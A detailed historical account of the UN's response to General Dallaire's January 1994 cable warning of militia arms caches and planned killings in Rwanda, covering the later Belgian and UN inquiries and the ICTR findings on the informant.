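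Major Hock, the Belgian intelligence analyst, wrote on 2 February that having to work with the gendarmerie handicapped UNAMIR, because a section of the force "very often has links with criminals" (quoted in Dobbs). The defence minister's request for help may not have been sincere. According to the 1997 witness, the minister had himself supplied guns to the militia, and had tipped off Ngirumpatse after discussing the secure area with Dallaire.

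The gendarmerie was not wholly on the militia's side. On 7 April, the first day of the killing, Belgium's UN ambassador reported Dallaire's view that it had stayed loyal and was trying to calm things down. The ambassador's telex to Brussels, *Rwanda. Entretien avec Secgen adjoint Kofi Annan* (1994), blamed the Presidential Guard and parts of the army. A joint search might therefore have worked if UNAMIR had chosen the target and told the gendarmes only on the way there, since one evening's notice had been enough for Remera to be emptied. Headquarters' terms made this secrecy impossible because they required the gendarmerie to lead the search, so it would have needed the address in advance.

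Any serious search programme would also have had to include the RPF, or UNAMIR would have lost its claim to be impartial. Ruzibiza wrote that he was on a team that buried RPF weapons in northern Rwanda before UN observers reached the Ugandan border in 1993. Human Rights Watch, quoted by Université Paris 1, found that weapons and several hundred soldiers entered Kigali secretly, in addition to the 600 RPF soldiers the Accords allowed.

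### Threats to withdraw

While UNAMIR was asking to do more, Boutros-Ghali threatened to withdraw it. On 1 March, eight days after Gatabazi's death, he received Habyarimana's special envoy, Rwanda's transport minister André Ntagerura. According to the United Nations Inquiry, the Secretary-General spoke only about the political deadlock. He told Ntagerura that the UN had other priorities and could withdraw UNAMIR within 15 days if there was no progress.

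On 30 March the Secretary-General reported to the Security Council that the political process had stalled and security had deteriorated, and recommended extending the mandate by six months. Important members of the Council thought this too long. On 5 April the Council unanimously passed resolution 909, which extended the mandate by slightly less than four months, with a possible review after six weeks if there was still no progress. The Council also made its continued support, including some extra police, conditional on the parties carrying out the Accords. The resolution did not change UNAMIR's powers over weapons.

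Hannay, the British ambassador, later argued that this pressure had worked. Habyarimana flew to Tanzania and agreed to implement the peace accord, but the militia in Kigali still had its weapons.

### April 1994

Habyarimana and the president of Burundi were killed on the evening of 6 April when their plane was shot down as it returned to Kigali. Within hours, soldiers and militiamen were hunting down opposition politicians and Tutsi.

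The next morning Rwandan soldiers murdered Prime Minister Uwilingiyimana. Ten Belgian peacekeepers had been sent to guard her, and the soldiers took them to a military camp and killed them. According to the indictment of Ndindiliyimana, he was at a meeting about 100 metres away, learned there that the Belgians were in danger, and carried on with the meeting. In New York that morning, Belgium's ambassador saw Annan just after Dallaire had told Riza by telephone that at least three Belgians were dead.

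Belgium had at first wanted a stronger mandate for UNAMIR, but other governments would not support one. On 12 April Belgium told Boutros-Ghali that its troops would leave, and it then pressed for the whole force to withdraw. The killers had achieved what the informant described in January, but by attacking an escort rather than provoking a clash with a crowd. When Belgian soldiers left the École Technique Officielle, a school in Kigali where about 2,000 people had taken refuge, Rwandan soldiers and militiamen killed most of the people the Belgians had been protecting.

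The Council then argued for over a week about what to do with the rest of UNAMIR. Dallaire was asking headquarters for reinforcements, hoping they would deter the killers. Barnett, who had read the diplomatic cables, said at the 2014 conference in The Hague that the Secretariat never passed these recommendations on to the Council as clearly as Dallaire had made them. He also criticised the Secretariat for staying silent when Gambari put forward a proposal for the non-aligned countries on 14 April.

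On 13 April Boutros-Ghali sent the Council a letter that several governments took as a recommendation to withdraw. One of his advisers, Alvaro de Soto, denied the next day that it was one and said the aim was to adapt UNAMIR to the new conditions, with either 2,000 or 200 soldiers. David Scheffer, who had worked on Rwanda for the American government, said the letter had strongly influenced Washington. On 15 April the American delegate read out instructions to seek UNAMIR's complete withdrawal. Within hours the United States moved towards a British proposal to keep a minimal presence. On 21 April the Council cut the force to 270 in resolution 912.

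In mid-May the Council reversed itself and authorised about 5,500 troops, but the first did not arrive until June. The killing continued until the RPF defeated the government in July.

Estimates of the dead range from about half a million to more than a million. Dobbs puts the toll at at least half a million Tutsi, plus tens of thousands of Hutu whom the killers considered moderate. The Inquiry's figure of about 800,000 covers everyone killed in the genocide, while Rwanda's government counts more than a million. The totals differ partly because some cover only Tutsi and others include Hutu, and partly because researchers disagree about how many Tutsi lived in Rwanda before April 1994.

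## How the cable became public and what the 1999 Inquiry found

### The cable leaks, 1995 to 1997

The cable stayed confidential until November 1995, when the London *Observer* described it. A copy then appeared in Belgium, where people were furious that the UN had known for months about a plan to kill Belgian soldiers. "The Genocide Fax", a *New Yorker* article by Philip Gourevitch, told this story, and a US House subcommittee reprinted it in the record of a May 1998 hearing. Belgian newspapers also reported that headquarters had ordered Dallaire not to act. The order itself did not become public, so nobody outside the UN could tell who had written it or how far up the organisation the cable had gone.

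Some Belgian members of parliament wanted an inquiry, but for months the majority would not agree to one. A Chamber of Representatives document lists the attempts. The Senate voted down motions on 30 November 1995 and 21 March 1996, despite new revelations in between. On 6 March 1996 the Chamber rejected a milder motion that only asked the government for a detailed report. The Senate eventually set up an ad hoc group, then a special commission and finally a full commission of inquiry, which heard more than 100 witnesses in 1997.

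By September 1997 the *Washington Post* also had a copy of the cable. Alain Destexhe, a senator on the commission, considered the cable a key document in the investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Could Have Hindered Rwanda Killing, Panel Says*. The newspaper said the informant had revealed the government's plan to exterminate thousands of civilians, but Dallaire had reported this in the cable only as the informant's suspicion.

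The senators also wanted to question UN officials, including Dallaire. Annan, who had become Secretary-General in January 1997, refused to testify or to let Dallaire testify. Gourevitch (1998), in *early premonitions and the warning of what was to come*, quotes Annan's letter to the Belgian government. Annan wrote that the UN Charter gave officials immunity for official acts, and that he did not see how waiving it "was in the interest of the Organization". UN officials need some immunity so that governments with a grievance can't take peacekeepers to court, but the senators were not prosecuting anyone, and Annan was protecting his own former department from their questions. Dallaire did send them a written submission about the deaths of the ten Belgian soldiers.

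### What the Belgian senators concluded

The commission reported on 6 December 1997. Mahoux and Verhofstadt (1997), in *Parliamentary commission of inquiry regarding the events in Rwanda*, described failures in 17 areas and concluded that no single person or authority was fully responsible. They held a small circle of Rwandan leaders responsible for preparing and directing the genocide. Among outsiders, they blamed the permanent members of the Security Council, particularly the United States, for emptying the mandate of its substance. They also wrote that the UN Secretariat and its peacekeeping department had performed badly during the mission, and named Boutros-Ghali and Annan as their respective heads.

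The commission treated the refusal to protect the informant as a separate failure. It wrote that it did not understand how the UN, the United States, France and Belgium had handled a source whose information later proved correct. It also criticised Belgium's military intelligence service.

The senators examined how leaving the weapons in place had affected UNAMIR, but did not try to settle whether its mandate allowed raids. Mahoux and Verhofstadt argued that by not clearing out arms caches and not reacting to provocations, UNAMIR had lost credibility and given Rwandans the impression that they could obstruct it without consequences. Its soldiers, afraid of making mistakes, had fallen into "psychological disarmament". The senators thought this partly explained why the lieutenant who led the ten Belgians let Rwandan soldiers disarm him on 7 April. They held the UN and Dallaire responsible,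 and to some extent the Belgian commanders in Kigali. This was harsh on Dallaire, who had kept asking to seize the caches and whom Annan had not allowed to testify.

The commission was also hard on its own government. Willy Claes, the foreign minister, had tried to get UNAMIR a stronger mandate, but the commission thought he could have done much more. It asked why Belgium had not launched a diplomatic offensive before the Council renewed the mandate on 5 April, since it launched one barely ten days later, when it was withdrawing its troops.

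### Headquarters' reply comes out, 1998

The cable was therefore public well before Gourevitch wrote about it. His article revealed headquarters' reply of 11 January. Eckhard, the UN spokesman, had complained that the UN was being blamed unfairly, but someone with access to UN files disagreed and faxed Gourevitch the reply, which had Annan's name at the top and Riza's signature. The article appeared in early May 1998, in the issue dated 11 May.

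Riza, by then Annan's chief of staff, told Gourevitch, "I was responsible." He added that Annan had not been "oblivious of what was going on". Part of Riza's job was to keep Annan informed, and Annan would have seen the exchange within two or three days, when he went through his copies of the cables.

Riza argued that the cable had seemed much less remarkable in January 1994 than it did afterwards. The daily cables made a stack about a foot high, he said, and many contained hyperbole. Dallaire had reported "something that was forecast" rather than an incident with casualties. Riza also pointed out that headquarters had arranged for the Belgian, French and American embassies to learn of the warning. If the Belgians in particular had been seriously afraid, he said, they would have "battered down our doors".

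This last argument has some force, because Belgium's soldiers were the ones under threat. But Riza was only partly right when he said that nothing in the following months had corroborated Dallaire's warning. Nobody had confirmed that the militia meant to exterminate the Tutsi, but a UNAMIR officer had seen guns in the MRND's headquarters on 12 January, and on 2 February Booh-Booh told New York that he was receiving "more and more reliable and confirmed information" about militias stockpiling arms.

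Gourevitch also found that in May 1994, during the genocide, Annan had told a US Senate hearing that peacekeepers could defend themselves, including by taking pre-emptive action against armed groups that stopped them from doing their work. He said that commanders in Somalia and Bosnia had been very reluctant to use force. He did not mention Rwanda, where four months earlier his department had forbidden a commander to seize a militia's weapons.

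Gourevitch overstated his case in places. He wrote that the informant had explicitly traced the plans to Habyarimana's court, although the informant had told Marchal that the president did not fully control his party. Some newspaper coverage was worse. The headline of Usborne (1998), *UN chief 'knew Rwanda genocide was on the way'*, presented a militiaman's suspicion, which Dallaire had passed on with reservations, as something Annan knew.

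On 5 May the House subcommittee held its third hearing on Rwanda. Its chairman, Christopher Smith, put Gourevitch's article in the record and said that the informant had warned the UN's leaders and the United States, who had apparently not acted on the warning. Destexhe came to testify and attached a UN code cable to his statement. Nobody from the State Department was there to explain what Washington had done with the warning. The department had cited a rule that its officials could not testify while the Secretary of State was appearing elsewhere in Congress, but the Secretary, Madeleine Albright, was abroad. The Defense Department then cited the State Department's absence as a reason not to attend either.

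Annan was travelling in Africa and due in Kigali that week. He dismissed the article as an "old story", according to IPS's *Annan's Qualified Apology for Inaction in Rwanda* (1998). The UN said in a statement that the fundamental failure had been "the lack of political will, not the lack of information". On 7 May he told Rwandans in Kigali that everyone who cared about the country wished they could have prevented the genocide. "Looking back now, we see the signs which then were not recognised," he said. His hosts received him coldly. His explanation fits poorly with the UN's statement, because if information was not the problem, officials must have recognised at least some of the signs. Annan's own department had thought Dallaire's cable serious enough to answer twice in about a day.

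### Annan appoints a panel

On 18 March 1999, ten months after the visit to Kigali, Annan wrote to the Security Council that he intended to appoint an independent inquiry into what the UN had done during the genocide. The Council's members supported the idea. In May he chose Carlsson to chair the panel, with Han Sung-Joo, a former foreign minister of South Korea, and Rufus Kupolati, a retired Nigerian lieutenant-general, as members. They started work on 17 June and had six months to finish.

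Annan promised the Inquiry's members unrestricted access to UN documents and to everyone involved. They went through the files of the Secretary-General's office, the peacekeeping and political departments, and UNAMIR. They also interviewed more than 100 people in Rwanda, Tanzania, Brussels, Paris, New York and Washington.

The United Nations Inquiry had much less access to governments. It acknowledged that some governmental sources had given it documents, but Carlsson told reporters that the panel had not seen national government papers or been able to interview Albright, the American ambassador to the UN in 1994. Other senior American officials did talk to the panel. He was speaking on 16 December 1999, the day after the date of the report, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999). The UN's own files also contain little about what officials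 in New York and Kigali said to each other by telephone.

Annan was choosing the people who would judge him and Riza, and the panel would report to him. Its terms of reference covered a chronology, an evaluation of the mandate and resources, conclusions and lessons, but not who should be punished. When a reporter asked whether Annan had been negligent, Carlsson said the panel's task was to find out what had happened, not to enforce accountability. Another reporter asked why the panel was "apologizing for the Secretariat", and Carlsson denied that it was.

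Because Annan had appointed the panel, any leniency was most likely to concern the refusal to allow the raid, the decision that he and Riza most needed to defend. However, none of the panel's members depended on Annan for a career, and they criticised both men by name. He had also given them access to the files and to UN officials, after refusing to let those officials testify to the Belgian senators. The shortage of government papers probably worked against the Secretariat if anything, since the panel could follow a cable from desk to desk in New York but not in Washington or Paris.

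### The finding on the mandate

The Inquiry saw no reason, given the context, "to criticize the decision taken by the Secretariat" to forbid the raid, although it is commonly believed to have condemned headquarters for it. The context was that the Council had deliberately given UNAMIR a smaller role in the weapons secure area than the Arusha Accords had envisaged, and that officials were worried about a trap and the safety of the force. The Inquiry considered it very important whether the raid fell within the mandate, and noted that Dallaire thought it did while Baril, Annan, Riza and Annabi firmly believed it did not.

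The Inquiry wrote that "serious mistakes were made in dealing with the cable". Anyone who reads only that sentence will naturally but wrongly assume that the Inquiry counted the refusal as one of the mistakes.

The Inquiry accepted headquarters' interpretation of the mandate as one that officials could reasonably hold, but it did not rule that the raid would have exceeded the mandate or say that Dallaire's interpretation was wrong. Carlsson went further at the press conference, saying that searching for the weapons had not been within the mandate. Kupolati said there that the Secretariat had "reacted appropriately" and had failed only by not following up.

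The Inquiry gave little argument for this finding. It called the phrase about a secure area "established by the parties" the key to the question, as Annan had in February, but did not explain why. The fear of a trap was a reason to think the raid unwise but had no bearing on whether the mandate allowed it. The Inquiry may have been lenient toward Annan, but there is no evidence that he influenced the wording. The finding is still reasonable, since the resolution left room for headquarters' cautious reading.

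The Inquiry thought the 135 weapons were too few to have determined the outcome of the genocide. But it was certain that headquarters, by forbidding the raid, had shown the Interahamwe and its allies that UNAMIR would not act forcefully against hidden weapons. The Belgian senators had made much the same point about UNAMIR's credibility.

### The mistakes it did find

The Inquiry criticised Dallaire for sending the cable only to Baril, saying that information about a plan to exterminate the Tutsi should have gone at least to the under-secretaries-general for peacekeeping and political affairs. Sending it only to Baril did no harm in the peacekeeping department, because he passed it on. The omission mattered more for Jonah and Goulding in the political department, but Annan and Riza could easily have shown them the cable.

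The Inquiry found that Annan and Riza did not brief Boutros-Ghali about the cable. It inferred from their cautious instructions to UNAMIR that they had understood how significant the information was. The Inquiry knew that the Secretary-General's office routinely received copies of all cables, but evidently did not consider this a briefing.

One of Boutros-Ghali's closest aides told Gourevitch that his boss had certainly not seen the cable itself but had probably heard "the essence of it", and Riza found this credible. If the aide was right, the lack of a briefing made less difference than the Inquiry thought, and Boutros-Ghali is harder to excuse for assuring Habyarimana on 14 January that the UN trusted his leadership.

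The Inquiry also criticised the failure to inform the Security Council. It considered the threats in the cable too serious for headquarters to share with only three embassies in Kigali. A week earlier the Council had made its continued support for UNAMIR conditional on progress in the peace process, so it had an obvious interest in knowing that a militia was trying to wreck that process. The Inquiry thought the Council should have heard by early February at the latest, when Booh-Booh reported that Habyarimana had done nothing and that security was getting worse. It called Boutros-Ghali's vague mention of the affair on 31 May "too little, and certainly far too late".

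The Inquiry used its strongest language about the follow-up, finding it "incomprehensible" that UN officials had not done more with the informant's information. It said that once they had decided to rely on Habyarimana, they should have kept constant pressure on him to do what he had promised. It also said that a threat to exterminate a group of people required a more forceful response than one meeting with the president and another with his party.

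The Inquiry found in the archives a further reason to doubt that Habyarimana was as ignorant as headquarters had told Booh-Booh and Dallaire to assume. About a week before they delivered the warning on 12 January, Dallaire had complained to him in person that someone was distributing weapons to his supporters. Habyarimana said he was unaware of this but would tell them to stop if it was true. He gave much the same answer to the warning, promising to investigate.

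Annan and Riza argued that UNAMIR could not raid arms caches under its mandate. If they were right, then they knew that the force lacked the power to deal with a danger it was reporting almost daily. Only the Security Council could give it that power. The Inquiry thought that headquarters should have told the Council about this fundamental weakness in the mandate and asked it to consider a change. It found no evidence that anyone did. Dallaire and Booh-Booh had given headquarters plenty of occasions to raise the matter by repeatedly asking for a more assertive approach in January and February. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum has also criticised the department for its "passivity" in the face of these requests.

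Riza believed the Council would have refused to strengthen the mandate, and he may well have been right. But if it had been asked, the governments with the power to decide would have made the choice knowing what the informant had told UNAMIR.

The Inquiry also found that Headquarters should have followed up the threat to the Belgian soldiers more clearly, both for their safety and because it showed that extremists wanted to drive UNAMIR out. Boutros-Ghali, however, kept threatening to withdraw the force if the politicians made no progress, and the Inquiry concluded that this could have encouraged the extremists to obstruct the peace process. It did not fault the UN for accepting Belgian troops in a former Belgian colony, because both parties had agreed to them and nobody else was offering soldiers who were as well equipped.

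The Inquiry's findings on the cable do not mention the refusal to protect the informant, although the Belgian senators had devoted a separate finding to it. The omission matters because the refusal may have deprived UNAMIR of its chance to see his lists of Tutsi.

### The overriding failure

The Inquiry treated the cable as one part of a much larger failure. In its view, the overriding problem was a lack of resources and a lack of will to commit what was needed to prevent or stop the genocide. UNAMIR was too small and arrived too slowly, and many of its troops were badly trained and equipped. The mission depended on the peace process succeeding, and nobody had planned what it should do if the process failed. Even so, the Inquiry believed that 2,500 soldiers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres that began after the president's plane came down.

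This broader finding is similar to what the UN had been saying since May 1998, that governments had lacked the will to act. It was convenient for the Secretariat, but the Inquiry also criticized the Secretariat itself. It put the blame for the limits of the original mandate first on the Secretariat, because officials had misjudged the peace process and recommended fewer troops than the reconnaissance team thought necessary. It also held the Secretariat primarily responsible for the UN's weak political analysis, and gave the handling of the cable as an example.

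The United Nations Inquiry found that before April 1994, UNAMIR, headquarters and key governments had information about a threat to exterminate the Tutsi, organised killings, death lists, arms deliveries and hate propaganda. The Inquiry described the weak response to Dallaire's cable as "only part of this wider picture of failed response to early warning". Belgium, France and the United States shared the blame because UNAMIR had kept them informed.

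At the press conference, Han was more lenient than the report he had just signed. He said it had been "difficult, if not impossible", for the Secretariat to conclude from the cable that genocide was coming. When a reporter asked how that could be, given the cable's language, Han replied that the Secretariat lacked the right expertise. The report found clear indications in early 1994 that people were planning mass killings, as well as warning signs of a possible genocide. Officials could have told the Council that someone might be planning to exterminate the Tutsi of Kigali without being sure that a genocide was coming.

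### How governments received the report

Annan said he fully accepted the Inquiry's conclusions, including its finding that he had failed to brief his superior. In his covering letter to the Security Council, published with the report (United Nations, 1999), he praised the panel for its diligence and efficiency. He also urged governments to think about how the UN could respond better to conflicts.

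The Council first met specifically to discuss the report on 14 April 2000, four months after its publication. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, presided. According to the United Nations (2000) summary of the debate, Carlsson told the Council the main lesson of the cable was that officials must share with the whole Council any information about a threat to exterminate a population, and that action must follow.

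The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, was more critical of the refusal than the Inquiry. He thought that simply replying that the raid would exceed the mandate was not a proper way to handle the cable. He said that Rwanda's seat on the Council had complicated matters, but that the other 14 members should have heard about the cable without delay.

Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, partly excused the Secretariat. He said there seemed to have been a perception in 1994, which he thought "probably justified", that the Council did not have the stomach to hear the plain truth and respond to it. This was a significant admission from a permanent member, and it supports Riza's belief that the Council would not have welcomed the cable. However, officials who keep bad news from governments for that reason also make it easier for those governments to do nothing.

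Richard Holbrooke said that the United States accepted its shortcomings. The French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, said that France's parliament had already held an investigation. He said that France had underestimated the rise of extremism in Rwanda, but that other governments and the Secretariat had made no better use of what they knew.

Only Malaysia criticized the Inquiry's methods. Its representative complained that the panel had taken evidence from only one side, the RPF and its collaborators, when it could also have interviewed Rwandans in exile. This complaint has some substance as a criticism of what the Inquiry wrote about Rwandan politics, but it hardly affects the findings on the cable, which rest mainly on the UN's own files and its officials' memories. He also regretted that the panel had not tried to identify the perpetrators. That complaint was misplaced, because Annan had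 asked the panel to examine the UN's conduct and a UN court was already trying the perpetrators.

Rwanda's representative, Joseph Mutaboba, told the Council that "the Carlsson report is your report" and that what mattered was what its members did with it. He asked for a small Marshall Plan to help the survivors and rebuild the country.

The Inquiry examined governments only where their positions affected the UN's response, and left the rest to others, including a panel that the Organization of African Unity had already appointed. That panel, under Ketumile Masire, a former president of Botswana, published *Rwanda: The Preventable Genocide* in July 2000. The report was much harsher about individual countries. It concluded that a few outside powers could have prevented the genocide, stopped it or greatly reduced the killing. It named France, for its influence over Habyarimana's government,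 the United States, for its conduct in the Security Council, and Belgium, for withdrawing its troops. It also blamed church leaders in Rwanda, and condemned the Organization of African Unity and most African heads of state for their silence during the killing. Carlsson's panel had called for an apology and for help with rebuilding Rwanda, while Masire's panel argued that the outsiders who had failed the country owed it reparations.

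## What later evidence showed about the informant

UNAMIR lost track of Jean-Pierre in February 1994. In his 2003 memoir, Dallaire wondered whether the informant had gone back to the Interahamwe, angry at the UN, and taken part in the genocide. In April 2003, ICTR investigators interviewed Jean-Pierre's widow, Genevieve, who told them he had joined the RPF. The tribunal kept her statement confidential, but Dobbs published it in January 2014 with other papers from the trials.

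### Jean-Pierre Abubakar Turatsinze

Turatsinze had a Hutu father and a Tutsi mother. He had converted from Christianity to Islam, the religion of fewer than two per cent of Rwandans, and added the name Abubakar. In 1990 he married Genevieve, a Tutsi. She said they had three children, including twins born shortly before the genocide, though Dallaire's cable mentioned four.

When Turatsinze married, he was the driver for Donat Hakizimana, the prefect (governor) of Kibuye in western Rwanda. In October 1990 Hakizimana became head of the intelligence service and took Turatsinze with him to Kigali. Turatsinze's new patron there was Mathieu Ngirumpatse, who became the MRND's national secretary in 1992 and its president in 1993. Ngirumpatse used Turatsinze as a go-between with the Interahamwe.

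Part of the informant's job was to hand out weapons. According to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, his bosses found him arrogant and undisciplined, and suspected him of selling many of the guns to rebels in Burundi for his own profit. If he did, he needed to leave Rwanda whether or not he objected to killing Tutsi. But the suspicion also supports his claim that he had access to the party's guns, because he couldn't have sold them otherwise.

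In late 1993 or early 1994, the informant told his wife that the MRND was planning massacres and that, if he stayed in the party, he would have to start by killing her and his mother. Both women were Tutsi, so she concluded that the Tutsi would be the victims. Telling her this could not help him get asylum, which suggests that he believed at least some of what he told UNAMIR. However, she recalled the conversation nine years later, after the genocide.

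After the UN refused to protect him, Turatsinze went to Tanzania, where he met relatives who belonged to the RPF. About two weeks before Habyarimana's death, he joined the rebels in northern Rwanda. He was "in very good books with senior members of the R.P.F.", according to Dobbs's *The Shroud Over Rwanda's Nightmare* (2014). Late in 1994, Abdoul Karim Harelimana, a member of the new government, sent the family word that Turatsinze had died in battle. His widow never learned where or how he died, or even whether he was "surely dead".

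Some witnesses at the ICTR thought the informant might have been an RPF agent from the start. Dobbs found no reliable evidence that he was one in January 1994, though the RPF soon learned that UNAMIR had a source in the Interahamwe and may have offered him protection. The UN and three embassies had turned him away and he had relatives among the rebels, so his move in March does not show that he was already working for the RPF. If he was an agent, he had a further reason to exaggerate the MRND's plans, but UNAMIR did see guns in the party's building.

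### Weapons and training: confirmed

The ICTR examined Turatsinze's information in two large trials. It gave judgment on Colonel Théoneste Bagosora and three other army officers in December 2008, and on Ngirumpatse and Édouard Karemera, the MRND's vice-president, in February 2012. The judges in both cases could accept a charge only if the prosecution had proved it beyond reasonable doubt, so rejecting a charge did not mean they had found that the informant lied.

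His claims about weapons and training are the best supported. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda found that the army armed the militia, which matches what he said about the guns. In *The Prosecutor v. Édouard Karemera et al* (2012), the judges also found that the training had started in 1993, in army camps and elsewhere. Ngirumpatse and other party leaders had arranged it with local officials, the defence minister, the head of the minister's office and parts of the army.

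The prosecution had a letter that Ngirumpatse, the national secretary of Habyarimana's party, wrote to the president on 15 February 1993, soon after an RPF offensive, urging him to begin training civilian youth in secret. Ngirumpatse testified that he had meant young people in general, not the Interahamwe. Even so, the letter makes Habyarimana's surprise in January 1994 harder to believe, since he had already received a very similar proposal. Agnès Ntamabyaliro, a former justice minister, testified that the cabinet had heard about the training of the Interahamwe before the Arusha Accords, and that all the ministers present had agreed it should stop.

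A witness known as UB estimated that more than 1,700 people had trained in the camps, close to the figure in Dallaire's cable. He testified in 2006, more than ten years after the cable leaked, so his estimate may not be independent of it. He was also in prison for his part in the genocide, as were several other witnesses on both sides. The judges treated their evidence with caution, but the accounts agreed with one another and some witnesses had selected or trained the men themselves. Defence witnesses mostly said they had heard of no training, which the judges considered weaker evidence than testimony from people who had seen it.

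### His own position: partly confirmed

At their trial, Ngirumpatse and his co-accused Joseph Nzirorera, who died before the judgment, dismissed Turatsinze as an uneducated driver who ran errands. The judges did not believe them and found beyond reasonable doubt that he was the liaison between the MRND's leadership and the Interahamwe nationwide. One witness had thought Turatsinze was the head of the militia. Another said that he and Turatsinze had collected firearms together from a private house.

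Turatsinze was probably not a military instructor, though the cable's phrase "top level trainer" suggests that he was. According to Dobbs, the judges in the Bagosora case found that he had wrongly claimed to have received commando training from the army. Captain Claeys, who was present on 10 January, gave the tribunal a more charitable account in 2006. He testified that Turatsinze had called himself responsible for training but had never claimed to be a soldier or to have taught the courses himself. Claeys assumed that Turatsinze arranged the buses and barracks, and compared him to an operations officer.

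UNAMIR's officers may therefore have introduced some of the exaggeration as they passed the story on. Claeys also recalled Turatsinze saying that the party paid him to train men in close combat and discipline, which sounds more like an instructor's job. His real position matters more than his military skill in judging the cable. A liaison to the party's leaders could know where its guns were without being able to teach anyone to fire them, though he might not know everything those leaders intended.

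### Registration and extermination: not proved

The Bagosora judges doubted that anyone had ordered Turatsinze to register all the Tutsi in Kigali. They accepted that the Interahamwe kept lists of suspected opponents of the regime, but found that the lists were "not focused exclusively on ethnicity" and named people suspected of working with the RPF. UNAMIR never saw the lists Turatsinze said he had compiled, so his claim remains unconfirmed.

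In practice, a list of suspects could differ little from a list of Tutsi, because government propaganda since 1990 had branded every Tutsi an accomplice of the rebels. A militiaman told to list the accomplices in his neighbourhood might have written down most of its Tutsi. But the cable describes an order to register all Tutsi, and the evidence at the tribunal did not support the existence of such an order.

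The informant's suspicion that the purpose was extermination also remains unproved. In the Karemera case, the prosecution alleged that party leaders had trained the Interahamwe to kill Tutsi. Most of its own witnesses said the aim was to help the army against the RPF or to protect officials. Two said it was to kill Tutsi generally, one relying on how the prefect of Kigali had used the word "enemy" and the other on what militiamen said when drunk. A third said the MRND wanted to test its ability to carry out a genocide if the war resumed, but did not explain how he knew. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda called this evidence speculative.

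Drunken talk is poor evidence of what a party's leaders had decided, but it may be better evidence of what the trained men expected to do. Turatsinze worked with these men and could have formed his suspicion from similar talk. He had told Marchal only that he suspected extermination, and the judges' findings are consistent with that suspicion having been sincere and even correct.

### The plan against the Belgians: unknown

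The Belgian intelligence report on the leaders' meeting of 7 January gives some support to Turatsinze's claim that the next day's demonstrators were meant to provoke Belgian soldiers and kill some of them. On 7 April Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgians, and Belgium withdrew its troops.

No Belgian died at the demonstration. The soldiers who murdered the Belgians in April did so in an army camp, after the president's death and without the street clash that Turatsinze had described. They may have been carrying out an adapted version of the January plan or acting on the anger and rumours of that morning, and what he said in January is not enough to determine which.

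### Why a correct prediction is not enough

In the Bagosora case, the judges held that the accuracy of several of Turatsinze's predictions did not by itself prove his information reliable. In hindsight this can easily seem perverse, since he warned of the extermination of the Tutsi and it happened within three months.

The prediction does count in his favour, but how much depends on how likely the killing was if he had been guessing. Suppose that an analyst in January 1994 thought it equally likely that Turatsinze knew of a real plan and that he did not. Suppose also that the chance of mass killing within a few months was 90 per cent if he knew of a plan and 30 per cent if he did not. Both figures are invented for illustration. Once the killing began, the analyst should have raised the probability that he had known from 50 to 75 per cent:

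0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If Rwanda was already so dangerous that mass killing had a 60 per cent chance of happening without a plan, the result is only 60 per cent. Someone who thinks anybody could have seen the genocide coming should give the informant less credit for predicting it. His claim about the Belgians was more specific, and so less likely to come true if he was guessing, which makes the murders of 7 April stronger evidence of his credibility than the killing in general.

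The informant may also have been right about the outcome but wrong about the reasons. He warned about a militia that the army was arming with rifles, but according to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum, the killers used machetes and other simple weapons in the vast majority of the murders. He also did not predict that someone would shoot down the president's plane, after which the genocide began. The officials who read the cable in January did not have the evidence that emerged in April, so whether they judged him sensibly depends on what they could have checked at the time.

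### What anyone could judge in January 1994

UNAMIR's job was to monitor the peace agreement, so it had "military information officers" instead of intelligence officers. It left the analysis to Brussels. Major Hock, the Belgian analyst, told the Belgian Senate in 1997 that Turatsinze was unreliable from the start because he was a deserter. Hock added that people regularly offered information for money or in the hope of becoming refugees, and that what Turatsinze said might have been disinformation.

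These reasons justified testing his story but were poor grounds for setting it aside. Almost anyone who could describe a secret militia from the inside would be a deserter from it and would probably need protection. Captain Deme had already seen the rifles in the party's headquarters when Hock dismissed the information on arms caches.

The French embassy's assessment of 12 January was more balanced, calling the account plausible but warning of possible disinformation. The embassy also had doubts about Twagiramungu's role in the affair, which were a good reason not to treat his word as conclusive.

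Twagiramungu later changed his mind about the informant, Turatsinze. In January 1994 he had been "100% sure" that Turatsinze wanted to get out of "all these killings and disruption". In 1997 he told the Belgian Senate that Turatsinze was a "little bandit", the kind who sells information or lies to gain advantages. In between, he had served as prime minister in the government the RPF set up after the genocide, fallen out with the RPF and gone into exile in Belgium. Dobbs thinks both statements probably reflect Twagiramungu's political fortunes more than the truth about the informant.

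Dobbs also finds it hard to explain why the Interahamwe would have trusted a man with a Tutsi mother and a Tutsi wife to help exterminate the Tutsi. This raises fair doubt about the mission the informant described, but less doubt that he worked for the militia, which the tribunal found proved. Robert Kajuga, the head of the Interahamwe, is himself widely reported to have had a Tutsi father.

UNAMIR could compare Turatsinze's claims with information from other people. Claeys testified that Deme's sources had told the mission in December 1993 that the Interahamwe were receiving military training, and had named several of the places. Ngirumpatse testified that on 9 January, the day before Turatsinze met Marchal, Foreign Minister Anastase Gasana publicly accused the MRND of training the militia to kill members of opposition parties. Gasana belonged to Twagiramungu's wing of the MDR, so his accusation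 and Turatsinze's approach may have come from the same circle, which makes the accusation weaker support than the reports from Deme's sources.

Dallaire told the ICTR in 2004 that these comparisons and his officers' own checks had convinced the officers that the informant, Turatsinze, was telling the truth, though he himself always had some doubt. His testimony is in *Annexe 46 : L'informateur « Jean-Pierre » selon le général Roméo Dallaire*. By mid-January, UNAMIR could reasonably believe that the army was helping to train the militia, that the MRND was hiding weapons, and that Turatsinze had access to them. It could not confirm that the Tutsi were being registered, or why. Because he had been right about the guns, UNAMIR had good reason to investigate the rest of his story, which would have meant protecting him and asking to see the lists.

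### How far was the genocide planned in advance?

The cable is central to a dispute about when planning for the genocide began. People who believe that its leaders planned it well before April 1994 read the cable as a description of their preparations. The party and the army had secretly trained and armed a militia, hidden its weapons from UNAMIR and drawn up lists of enemies. In December 1993, anonymous army officers had warned Dallaire of planned massacres. Soldiers and militiamen began hunting down their victims within hours of Habyarimana's death.

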